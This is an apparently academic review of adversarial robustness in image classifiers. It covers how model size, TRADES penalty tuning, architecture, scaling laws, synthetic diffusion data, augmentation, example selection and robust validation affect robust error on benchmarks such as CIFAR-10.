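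Bubeck and Sellke left open how smoothness and training error together relate to robust error on new inputs. More and colleagues' lower bound on the robust generalisation gap partly answers this question. At a given training error, the bound is larger for a smoother model.

More and colleagues also derived a lower bound on *L* of order *n*^(1/*d*), which holds for any distribution of inputs. For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000^(1/3,072), or 1.004, so the bound hardly constrains an image classifier. For models with low robust loss, the bound also depends on the attack radius and weakens as the radius grows. Neither bound includes the number of parameters. Their work links smoothness to robust error, but it doesn't show that larger models have lower robust error.

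### Simple models in which extra parameters hurt

Two exact analyses of adversarial training seem to contradict the advice to use a large model. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, found that error under attack follows a double-descent curve as the number of parameters grows relative to the number of examples. The error is lowest below the interpolation threshold, so a small model is best.

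This is weak evidence about neural networks. In linear regression of this kind, a small model is also best when there is no attack. A linear model also has one parameter per input value, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of input length.

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, avoided both problems with a random-features model, the type in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent. Its number of fixed random functions, *N*, can grow while the inputs stay the same. The true rule was linear with a weight vector of length 1, and the attacker could move an input by a distance of up to ε. They derived the error of the adversarially trained model in the limit where *N*, *n* and *d* all grow in proportion. With three examples per input dimension, the results were:

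- With almost no attack, error was lowest for an infinitely large model.
- With attacks up to ε = 0.5 and no label noise, the best model had more parameters than examples, but a finite number of them. Beyond that size, error rose.
- With ε of 1 or more, error rose to a peak and then fell, but it was higher at every size than the error of a model that always predicts zero.

With a weak attack (ε = 0.1) and 100 or more examples per dimension, error increased with model size over the whole range in one of the plotted settings.

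The strongest attacks in this analysis change the input by a length of 1. This can shift the output of the true rule by as much as that output's standard deviation, so no useful model could withstand them. Under the weaker attacks, with clean labels and three examples per dimension, the best model was still overparameterised, and adding parameters did harm only beyond that size.

This does not contradict the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit their data below the noise level. A small model that fits loosely can have a small Lipschitz constant, and Hassani and Javanmard point out that interpolation may not help robustness at all. Their result does conflict with the width experiment by Rice and colleagues, where the widest networks did well even at the end of training. A likely reason is that deep networks learn their features and a random-features model cannot. The setups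 also differ, since the theory uses unstructured random inputs and a squared-error loss.

The effect of model size on robustness can also reverse depending on the type of attack. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) considers the smallest-norm linear model that fits the data. As the number of features grows, the Euclidean norm of the weights shrinks, so ℓ2 attacks do less damage. But the sum of the weights' absolute values does not shrink, so the same model can become more vulnerable to other attacks, such as ℓ∞ ones. A theoretical result about model size under ℓ2 attacks may therefore not hold for the ℓ∞ attacks that image benchmarks mostly use.

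### Wide networks need a larger penalty

A prediction is robustly correct only if it is correct on the unaltered image and the attack cannot change it. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020, not the group that proposed adversarial weight perturbation) measured these conditions separately. They defined perturbation stability as the share of test images on which the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, whether or not it was correct.

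They trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at different values of λ, the weight on its penalty. Many researchers had tuned λ on a small network and reused that value for a large one. The table compares the common value of 6 with the best value for each width. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer. Robust accuracy is accuracy against 20-step PGD, averaged over three runs.

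| Width factor | λ | Standard accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

When λ is fixed at 6, stability falls as the network widens, and width 10 is no more robust than width 5. Tuning λ for each width makes width 10 the most robust and keeps stability at about 72% at every width. The wider networks are then more robust because they classify more of the unaltered images correctly. The gain is 7.6 points from width 1 to width 5 but only 0.8 points from width 5 to width 10.

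The pattern was similar for ordinary adversarial training with an adjustable penalty. Width 5 was slightly ahead of width 10 at the usual setting (50.9% against 50.1%), but width 10 was ahead when each used its best setting (55.8% against 54.4%). The best setting for width 10 was the largest one tested, so a larger one might have done better. On CIFAR-100, raising λ from 6 to 18 improved the widest network from 30.5% to 33.0%.

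Tuning λ on a wide network takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues proposed a rule that adjusts it automatically. The user first tunes λ on a very narrow network and records the ratio of the ordinary loss to the extra loss under attack at the end of training. While the wide network trains, the rule raises λ when the ratio is below the recorded value and lowers it when the ratio is above. On the width-10 network, λ ended at 16.4 and robust accuracy was 56.5%. The whole procedure, including tuning the narrow network, took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for trying six values by hand.

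To explain the loss of stability, Wu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The bound grows with the square root of the network's width. This is compatible with the law of robustness, in which more parameters allow a smoother fit, because the law limits what the best possible model of a given size can do, whereas the bound describes networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. A wide network can be smoother than a narrow one, but training produces a smoother one only if the penalty is strong enough.

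### Where to put the parameters

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ considerably in robustness. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied WideResNet-34-10, a widely used network that processes an image in three stages, each made of five blocks of layers. They tried 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10.

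Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by around 6 percentage points. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was about 54%. It had half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th.

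The best of 125 candidates scores well partly by luck, so a controlled comparison is more convincing. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, but removing them from the last raised it. Narrowing the last stage had a similar effect. Cutting its width factor from 10 to 4 also gave about 54% robust accuracy, with only 17 million parameters, but cutting it further to 2 lowered robustness.

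Their theoretical explanation is that wider and deeper networks have a higher upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The bound assumes random weights, so it explains little about trained networks, and it does not by itself distinguish the last stage from the others. The experiments, which are better evidence, show that parameter count is a poor measure of useful capacity. They also agree with the finding that larger networks help as long as the extra capacity goes into the earlier stages.

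*RobArch* (2023) found the same pattern in four-stage networks, which were more robust when depth increased over the first three stages and dropped sharply in the last. It also found that combining settings that were each best on their own could make a network less robust, so a change that helped one architecture needs retesting in another.

### Dividing compute between parameters and images

Extra compute can be used for a larger network, more epochs on the same images, or training on new images. More epochs on the same images eventually cause robust overfitting, so the main choice is between a larger network and new images, which generative models can now supply in almost any quantity. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from model and dataset size.

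Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such laws for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using more than 200 training runs. They adversarially trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, nearly all of which the networks saw only once. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, measured by FID, which scores how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. Their FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.5, where zero is perfect.

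The main formula has the same form as one that researchers had used for language models:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The loss is the TRADES loss on test images. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows, but *E′* remains however large both become. Image quality affects the last two terms:

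$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The other fitted constants are *A* = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of generated images not used in the fit.

Training compute is about 7,822*ND* operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger model can train on fewer images. Suppose the budget can train 267 million parameters on 100 million images, and FID is 1.65. Then *B′* is 7.53, *E′* is 0.561, and the predicted loss is 0.064 + 0.109 + 0.561 = 0.734. The same budget could train 79 million parameters on 338 million images, for a predicted loss of 0.085 + 0.082 + 0.561 = 0.728. The smaller model size raises the predicted loss by 0.021, but the extra images lower it by 0.027.

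Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this by training the models. The previous best Wide ResNet, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy, was too large for its training budget according to all their fitted laws. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more images, reached 71.59%. With a larger budget, a network with 366 million parameters trained on 500 million images reached 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy, a record in 2024.

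The best way to divide compute between model size and number of images depends on image quality. With good images, the formula divides extra compute almost equally, so ten times the compute calls for about 3 times the parameters and 3.3 times the images, which is close to the usual advice for language models. For the worst images, another fitting method gave about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the images, because adding more poor images helps little.

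These results also show that the law of robustness can be misleading. With 500 million images of 3,072 values each, *nd* is about 1.5 trillion, around 4,000 times the number of parameters in the record model. But a network that sees each image only once or twice doesn't have to fit the training data below the noise level, so the law need not apply.

### Diminishing returns and the predicted plateau

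Because both exponents in the scaling law are small, halving the part of the loss that scale can reduce takes about 18 times the parameters and 20 times the images, or roughly 370 times the compute.

The formula predicts that loss would level off even with unlimited compute. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy under a PGD attack with a fitted straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. With perfect generated images, the remaining loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90% accuracy, compared with about 84% for the best generator they used. They estimated that people looking at the attacked images would also score about 90%, because some attacks change what the picture appears to show. A model would need about 10³⁰ operations to reach that level, which would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

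The exact height of the plateau is uncertain because it lies far outside the range of the experiments. A more complex formula, which fitted the poorest images better, gives a remaining loss of 0.52, which puts the plateau at about 87%. Both fits leave out small networks trained on large, good datasets, because these did worse than the formulas predicted. Including them barely changed the constants in the simpler formula, but that formula still doesn't justify choosing a very small network. The experiments cover one dataset, one family of networks and one way of training, and a better method could change the constants.

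*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti and others, 2023), a smaller study, reached a similar conclusion about compute. Unlike those of Bartoldson and colleagues, its scaling laws do not include image quality, so they cannot be used to predict the benefit of better generated images.

### Later work on scale

Later studies cover larger models and text, but they measure different things. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision models of many sizes and found that average attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions. A model can resist these and still fail against a worst-case attack, so the result is not evidence about robust error.

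*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines how the compute needed to make a model robust grows with its size. It includes a case study of spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same amount of text at every size. Adversarial training continued until a strong attack on the text succeeded less than 10% of the time. The compute this took grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.55 and 0.66 depending on which size the researchers left out of the fit. The compute for the original training grows faster, in direct proportion to size.

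At an exponent of 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much compute to reach the target, so robustness takes a smaller share of the total compute. But the type of attack used in training mattered more than model size. No model of any size reached the target after training with a weaker attack that used random tokens.

### Comparing sizes in practice

A fair comparison of widths on a fixed set of real images uses a separate λ and early stopping for each width, and measures robust validation accuracy at the best checkpoints. Recording stability is also useful and needs no extra attacks. If a wider network has higher standard accuracy but lower stability than a narrow one, λ is probably too low, and the width may be fine. Once the width is settled, narrowing the last stage is a further test that takes little compute because it makes the network smaller.

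If new images are available, researchers can test whether a network is too large for its compute budget by training a smaller one on more images with the same compute. The original is too large if the smaller network is more robust. When many people will use the model, it can make sense to choose a network smaller than the best size for training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, and it then takes about half as much compute to run.

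## Choosing training data and augmentation

The modern rule is to add data whenever possible. The case for this seems even stronger for adversarially robust models, because robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning. But in some theorems, extra data makes a robust model worse. Much of this conflict disappears once we specify which error each theorem is about.

### How many examples robust learning needs

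Schmidt and colleagues proved their result about robust error for a simple model with two overlapping classes. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

where *z* is a list of *d* independent standard normal numbers and θ\* has length √*d*, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise level σ is a small multiple of *d*^(1/4), which is well above 1 for images. A single coordinate therefore says little about the class, but all of them together identify it.

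A simple classifier averages *yx* over the *n* training examples to get a weight vector *w*, then predicts the sign of ⟨*w*, *x*⟩. In this model, one example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the same classifier needs on the order of ε²√*d* examples.

The difference comes from noise in the weights. After averaging, each weight contains noise of size σ/√*n*. The effects of this noise largely cancel on an unaltered input, but an attacker can choose the direction of change in each coordinate so that the effects add up. A new input scores about *d* on the correct side, and when noise dominates the weights, the attack lowers that score by about 0.8ε*d*σ/√*n*. The prediction stays correct only if *n* is above roughly 0.64ε²σ², and σ² grows in proportion to √*d*.

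A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so *d* is 3,072 and √*d* is about 55. Suppose every entry of θ\* is +1 or −1, σ is half of *d*^(1/4), or 3.7, and ε is 0.25. With one training example, the standard error is about 0.01% and the robust error about 19%. For a colour image 224 pixels square, *d* is 150,528 and σ is 9.8. One example still gives a standard error below 0.01%, but the robust error is close to 100%, and it takes about seven examples to bring it down to 1%. These counts are tiny because the classes are so simple, but their growth with dimension carries over to harder problems.

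A better algorithm cannot avoid this growth. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm given fewer than a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d* examples has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/*d*)/2, about the same as guessing.

The requirement depends on the data, however. In their other model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, and then robust learning needs no more data than standard learning. Adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness on MNIST. On SVHN, where no such step applied, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as the training set grew.

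### When extra data raises standard error

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) instead studied how more data affects an adversarially trained model's performance on unaltered inputs. Their theorems concern standard error or standard loss, so they can't contradict the result of Schmidt and colleagues.

Their clearest example has *N* columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary height in each column, and this height stays at zero unless a training example shifts it. The attacker can move a point by up to ε in each direction, where ε is at most half the distance between columns.

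If ε is below 2μ, standard error is zero for any number of examples. If ε is above 2μ and the training set contains the positive point of some column, the boundary has to drop to μ − ε, which is below −μ, to classify that point correctly under attack. The negative point in the same column is then on the wrong side, so each newly sampled column adds an error. With ten columns, the expected standard error is 5% after one training example and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as more examples are added.

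The extra data lowers robust error, the quantity that adversarial training minimises, even as it raises standard error. In a column with no training example, the boundary is at zero and the attacker can push either point across it. Once a column has an example, the model classifies one of its two points correctly under attack. The expected robust error therefore falls from 95% after one example to 67% after ten.

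Min and colleagues also state a theorem for two bell-shaped classes centred at μ and −μ, with a linear loss and a limit *W* on the size of each weight. It describes three regimes:

- With a weak adversary (ε well below μ), more data always lowers the standard loss.
- With a medium adversary (ε just below μ), the loss falls, rises and falls again as data accumulates.
- With a strong adversary (ε at or above μ), the loss rises once the training set is large enough.

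The proof of the medium regime contains a mistake. In one dimension, let *u* be the average of *yx* over the training examples. Adversarial training then minimises −*wu* + ε|*w*|, and if |*u*| is below ε the minimum is at *w* = 0. The proof instead uses a weight of size *W* with the opposite sign to *u*. For *u* = 0.5, ε = 0.9 and *W* = 1, that weight gives a training loss of 1.4, compared with 0 for a weight of zero. With the correct weight, the standard loss falls steadily for every ε below μ, so the medium regime disappears. The strong regime remains but is milder, because the loss rises only towards zero, the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

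Simulations with a loss that counts errors still give the medium regime some support, because the faulty formula does not apply to that loss. With μ and the noise level both at 1, standard error rose and then fell as the training set grew for attacks between 0.7 and 1.0, and it kept rising for stronger ones. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises its margin, more data began to hurt between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7, although each class centre was 1 from zero in both coordinates. In all these classification examples, more data hurts when the attack is nearly as large as the distance from a class to the boundary, or larger. If standard error rises as a training set grows, the threat model may be too large for the classes.

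### Adversarial training with few examples

In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) compared the robust error of adversarial and standard training. They found that adversarial training can lead to higher robust error when data is scarce.

Their linear model shows why. Suppose the first coordinate of each input is +6 or −6 and determines the label, and the other 999 are standard normal noise. There are 50 training examples. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by up to 4, which is never enough to change the true label.

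With so few examples in so many dimensions, the noise coordinates alone can separate the training set, with a margin γ of about 4.4. Standard training to convergence gives the useful coordinate and the noise direction weights in the ratio 6 to γ. Adversarial training behaves as if the useful coordinate had size 6 − 4 = 2, so the ratio becomes 2 to γ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε_tr the attack size in training, the robust error is

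$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(6-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}})(6-4)}{\gamma}\right)$$

This is about 0.3% for standard training (ε_tr = 0) and 18% for adversarial training (ε_tr = 4). The attack removes part of the signal from the training examples, so the classifier relies on accidental patterns in the noise instead.

Clarysse and colleagues then trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with an attacker who could place a black square of 2 × 2 pixels anywhere in an image. Susceptibility is the share of test images on which the attack changes the prediction.

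| Network | Training | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 44% | 50% | 64% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 52% | 40% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 45% | 47% | 62% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 53% | 45% | 68% |
| VGG-11 | Standard | 40% | 43% | 55% |
| VGG-11 | Adversarial | 48% | 34% | 63% |
| VGG-16 | Standard | 41% | 48% | 60% |
| VGG-16 | Adversarial | 50% | 42% | 65% |

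Adversarial training made every network's predictions more stable but raised standard error by 8 or 9 points. Robust error, which includes both unstable and incorrect predictions, went up in all four cases.

Early stopping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto landscape photographs, the attacker could brighten or darken the bird. With 20 training images and early stopping, average robust error was still higher after adversarial training (33.5%) than after standard training (29.1%). Using a stronger attack during training doesn't help. On CIFAR-10, a more thorough search for the worst position of the square lowered susceptibility but raised robust error.

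The result applies to what Clarysse and colleagues call directed attacks, such as masks, motion blur and poor lighting, which remove information about the class while leaving the object recognisable. The theorem also covers small ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, but the experiments do not show the same harm for the usual ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. The result also depends on having few examples. On Waterbirds, adversarial training became the better method at about 200 images. Anyone with a few hundred labelled images and a directed threat model should therefore train a standard model too and compare the two under attack.

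### Crops, masks and mixtures

Augmentation is the easiest way to get more training images. Random crops and horizontal flips are standard in adversarial training. Cutout hides a random square of each image, and mixup blends two images and their labels.

Rice and colleagues tuned cutout and mixup for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Final robust error was 48.8% with cutout and 49.1% with mixup, compared with 46.9% for early stopping alone. The best checkpoints, at 46.7% and 46.3%, were hardly better than early stopping. Weak settings did not remove the robust overfitting, and strong ones made the model underfit.

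Augmentation becomes useful when combined with weight averaging. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* explains that averaging works best over checkpoints that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Later checkpoints get worse when training uses only crops, which makes the averaged model worse, but their performance stays level with mixup. Without averaging, mixup reached a lower peak performance than crops, but with averaging it did better.

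CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, worked better. With weight averaging in both cases, it raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet by 3.06 points over crops, while mixup raised it by 0.91. The best CutMix model reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a previous record of 57.14% without extra data. Cutout and mixup are poor substitutes for early stopping, but CutMix is worth trying in training runs that already use weight averaging.

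Mixup, cutout and CutMix can only rearrange the images already in the training set. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, took 10,000 augmented images and found the most similar original image to each in the training and test sets. Ideally, the closest match would come from each set equally often, but for all three methods it was usually a training image. The split was much more even for images from an outside collection, which may explain why real extra data helps more.

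### Unlabelled images

Images from outside the training set usually have no labels, but a standard classifier trained on the labelled set can supply pseudo-labels. The robust model then trains on both sets. With 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, Rice and colleagues reached 40.2% robust error at the best checkpoint, more than six percentage points lower than with early stopping alone. No other method in their comparison clearly beat early stopping.

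However, their error swung widely between epochs late in training. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with the same number of pseudo-labelled images from the same source, and robust overfitting disappeared. Weight averaging improved the model further. Averaging is a sensible precaution with pseudo-labels because it smooths out such swings in error.

Evidence on standard error suggests that extra images can help in a way that early stopping can't, because they lower bias. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, estimated the bias and variance of adversarially trained networks on unaltered test images. Bias made up most of the error and grew with the size of the training attack. Early stopping lowered the variance but slightly raised the bias. Adding unlabelled data lowered the bias, as did starting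 from a network pretrained on other images.

Pseudo-labels are sometimes wrong, though, and the curse of sample size is a reason to be cautious about fitting them all closely. Testing on a held-out set with human labels shows whether the added images help.

### Images from diffusion models

When no suitable outside images exist, a generative model can make some. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in steps. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a classifier on images from a diffusion model that was fitted only to the CIFAR-10 training set. The classifier reached 63.58% robust accuracy, or 64.20% when they also used the usual augmentations.

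Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the stability analysis described earlier, repeated the approach with a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The diffusion model generates images for a requested class, so each one comes with a label. They varied the number of generated images while keeping the amount of training fixed. Every epoch had 50,000 images, normally 15,000 real and 35,000 generated. Over 400 epochs, the classifier therefore draws a generated image 14 million times. Dividing 14 million by the number of generated images in the set gives the average number of times each one is used.

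| Generated images | Average repeats of each | Best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

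With 500,000 generated images, the difference between the best and final checkpoints disappeared. This is probably mostly because the network sees each image less often and so has less chance to memorise it. Real images also repeat less, appearing about 120 times each instead of 400. The training curves support this explanation, since robust accuracy on the training images fell and test accuracy rose as the generated set grew. Without generated images, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was nearly 60 points at the end of training.

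Standard accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose, from 84.6% to 91.2%. So at the usual attack size on CIFAR-10, there is no sign of the harm Min and colleagues describe.

The standard rule that longer training helps also holds again when the synthetic set is large. With 20 million generated images, final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

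After generated images are added to the training data, other settings need to be checked again. With 5 million generated images, a batch size of 2,048 gave 65.5% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 63.9% for a batch size of 128 at the same learning rate. On real images alone, Pang and colleagues had found that larger batches gave worse results unless the learning rate was also raised. Extra augmentation also stopped helping. With 1 million generated images, none of the five methods that Wang and colleagues tried beat crops and flips, and CutMix lowered AutoAttack accuracy by half a percentage point.

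### What limits synthetic data

Increasing the number of generated images from 500,000 to 50 million added less than two points in the table above. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Compute is another limit, because a 400-epoch run is too short to use all 50 million images once. If the final checkpoint is clearly worse than the best one, the model is probably seeing the same images too often, and more images should help. If the two checkpoints are equally good, a longer run or a larger network is a better choice than more images.

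Robust accuracy drops substantially when the generated images are poor. Cutting the generator to five denoising steps raised FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, from 1.82 to 35.5, and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%. Above ten steps, the differences were small. Generating images without a requested class and labelling them afterwards lowered accuracy by about one point.

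A generator also can't supply much information that its own training data lacks. On Tiny ImageNet, adding 1 million images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet, which contains Tiny ImageNet, accuracy reached 31.3%. Most of that larger gain probably came from the extra real photographs used to train the generator, so a fair comparison requires reporting the generator's training data.

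Gains are also small among the most robust models. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 record was three points higher in robust accuracy than Wang and colleagues' result, but it took a larger network and 300 million distinct generated images, six times as many. Their scaling laws predict that robust accuracy would plateau even with perfect generated images, partly because some attacked test images no longer match their labels.

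### Selecting examples

If many images add little, selecting which ones to use could save compute. To build their set of 1 million images, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million and kept the fifth of each class that a standard classifier scored highest. They did not filter their larger sets this way, so the 1 million and 50 million image sets compared in the table differ in selection as well as size. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which trains networks whose robustness can be proved, picked its million at random to avoid inheriting the classifier's biases. In its preliminary tests, a mix of 30% real and 70% generated images worked best.

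Training data is still selected largely by rules of thumb. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) notes that most methods for choosing synthetic images use a classifier's confidence or an image-caption matching score, rather than learning the choice from data. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) analyses when a smaller, selected set works better than a larger one, using selection rules based on both label correctness and example difficulty. Neither paper studies robust error, where difficult examples can do more damage.

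*Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) describes data pruning for adversarial training as relatively underexplored. Existing methods either keep a small representative subset of the data or keep all of it but attack only some examples.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each batch. Their main method favours images near the decision boundary. It computes each image's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and selects images with probability proportional to

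$$\frac{1}{|\text{margin}|+\epsilon}$$

where ϵ here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An image with a margin of 0.1 is thus about 20 times as likely to be selected as one with a margin of 2. Because the formula ignores the sign of the margin, it also tends to skip images that the network gets confidently wrong, which may include mislabelled ones. The training loss combines the loss on the attacked images with the ordinary loss on the whole batch.

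| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | PGD-40 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack every image | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| Attack a quarter, small margins favoured | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| Attack a quarter, gradients similar to the batch average | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| Attack a random quarter | 71.3% | 30.2% |

The choice of images matters in this experiment, since the margin rule beats random selection by ten points. The evidence that it matches full adversarial training is weaker, because the full-training baseline reached only 38.0%. Rice and colleagues got about 53% under PGD-10 from the same type of network with early stopping, and the longer attack is unlikely to account for a gap of 15 points. Ye and colleagues also give no AutoAttack results, although their set-up mentions that test. Training time fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, even though the method attacked 75% fewer images. Attacking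 every image is the safer default until someone repeats the comparison against a well-tuned baseline.

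## Selecting a model with a validation set

The last of the five modern rules is to select the model with the best validation accuracy. This still works for robust models if selection uses robust error instead of standard error. But robust error is hard to measure, because any measurement depends on an attack, and a weak attack can make the wrong model look best.

### How many images to hold out

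Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a ResNet-18. The checkpoint with the lowest robust validation error had 46.9% robust error on the test set, 0.2 points higher than the 46.7% of the best checkpoint on the test set itself. The validation curve closely followed the test curve throughout training. Attacking the 1,000 held-out images after every epoch adds about 2% to the computation of PGD training, which already attacks the other 49,000.

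A score from 1,000 images is imprecise, however. If the true error is *p* and there are *n* images, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.469\times0.531}{1000}}\approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. That seems too coarse to separate two checkpoints one or two points apart.

Selection needs less precision than this because it compares models on the same images. If the 1,000 images happen to be hard, both models score worse, and the difference between them hardly changes. Only images that exactly one of the models gets wrong affect the difference. If the first model alone fails on a share *b* of the images and the second alone on a share *c*, the standard error of the difference is

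$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* at 6%, *c* at 4% and 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.0 point. Scoring each model on a separate set of 1,000 images would raise it to 2.2 points, and this method would need about five times as many images to match the paired comparison. Checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same images, so 1,000 images are often enough for early stopping. Models from different training methods may disagree more. If they disagree on 30% of the images, the standard error rises to 1.7 points, and a larger validation set is worthwhile.

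The selected model's validation score is also too optimistic, so the final estimate has to come from a test set that wasn't used for selection. If ten equally good models had independent sampling errors of 1.6 points, the one with the highest score would look about 2.4 points better than it is.

### The selection theorem

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, proved that choosing the candidate with the lowest robust validation error gives a classifier nearly as good as the best candidate. They consider two classes and an attacker who can move an input by a distance up to *r*. They measure a classifier *f* by its excess robust error 𝓔ᵣ(*f*), which is its robust error minus the lowest standard error that any classifier could achieve.

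Someone trains *N* candidates on one part of the data, then picks the candidate with the lowest robust error on *n*₂ separate validation examples. The excess robust error of the chosen classifier *f̂* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_r(\hat f)\big]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_r(f_{\text{best}})\big]+C\,\Big(\frac{\log 2N}{n_2}\Big)^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}$$

- The left side is the average excess robust error of the selected model.
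- The first term on the right is twice the excess of the best candidate, which nobody can identify in advance.
- The second term is the price of choosing with limited data. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 200 doubles log(2*N*), from 3.0 to 6.0, so twice as many validation examples keep the term at the same size.
- The exponent κ depends on α, which describes how rare ambiguous inputs are. The probability that an input's label is within *t* of a coin toss must be at most a constant times *t*^α. The exponent is close to 1/2 when α is near zero, 2/3 when α is 1, and closer to 1 for larger values.

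An exponent above 1/2 means that the extra error from selecting a model on a validation set falls faster than the usual sampling error as the set grows. The reason is similar to the argument for paired comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compare each candidate's loss with the ideal classifier's loss on the same examples. For a good candidate, the two losses rarely differ, so their difference has little variance.

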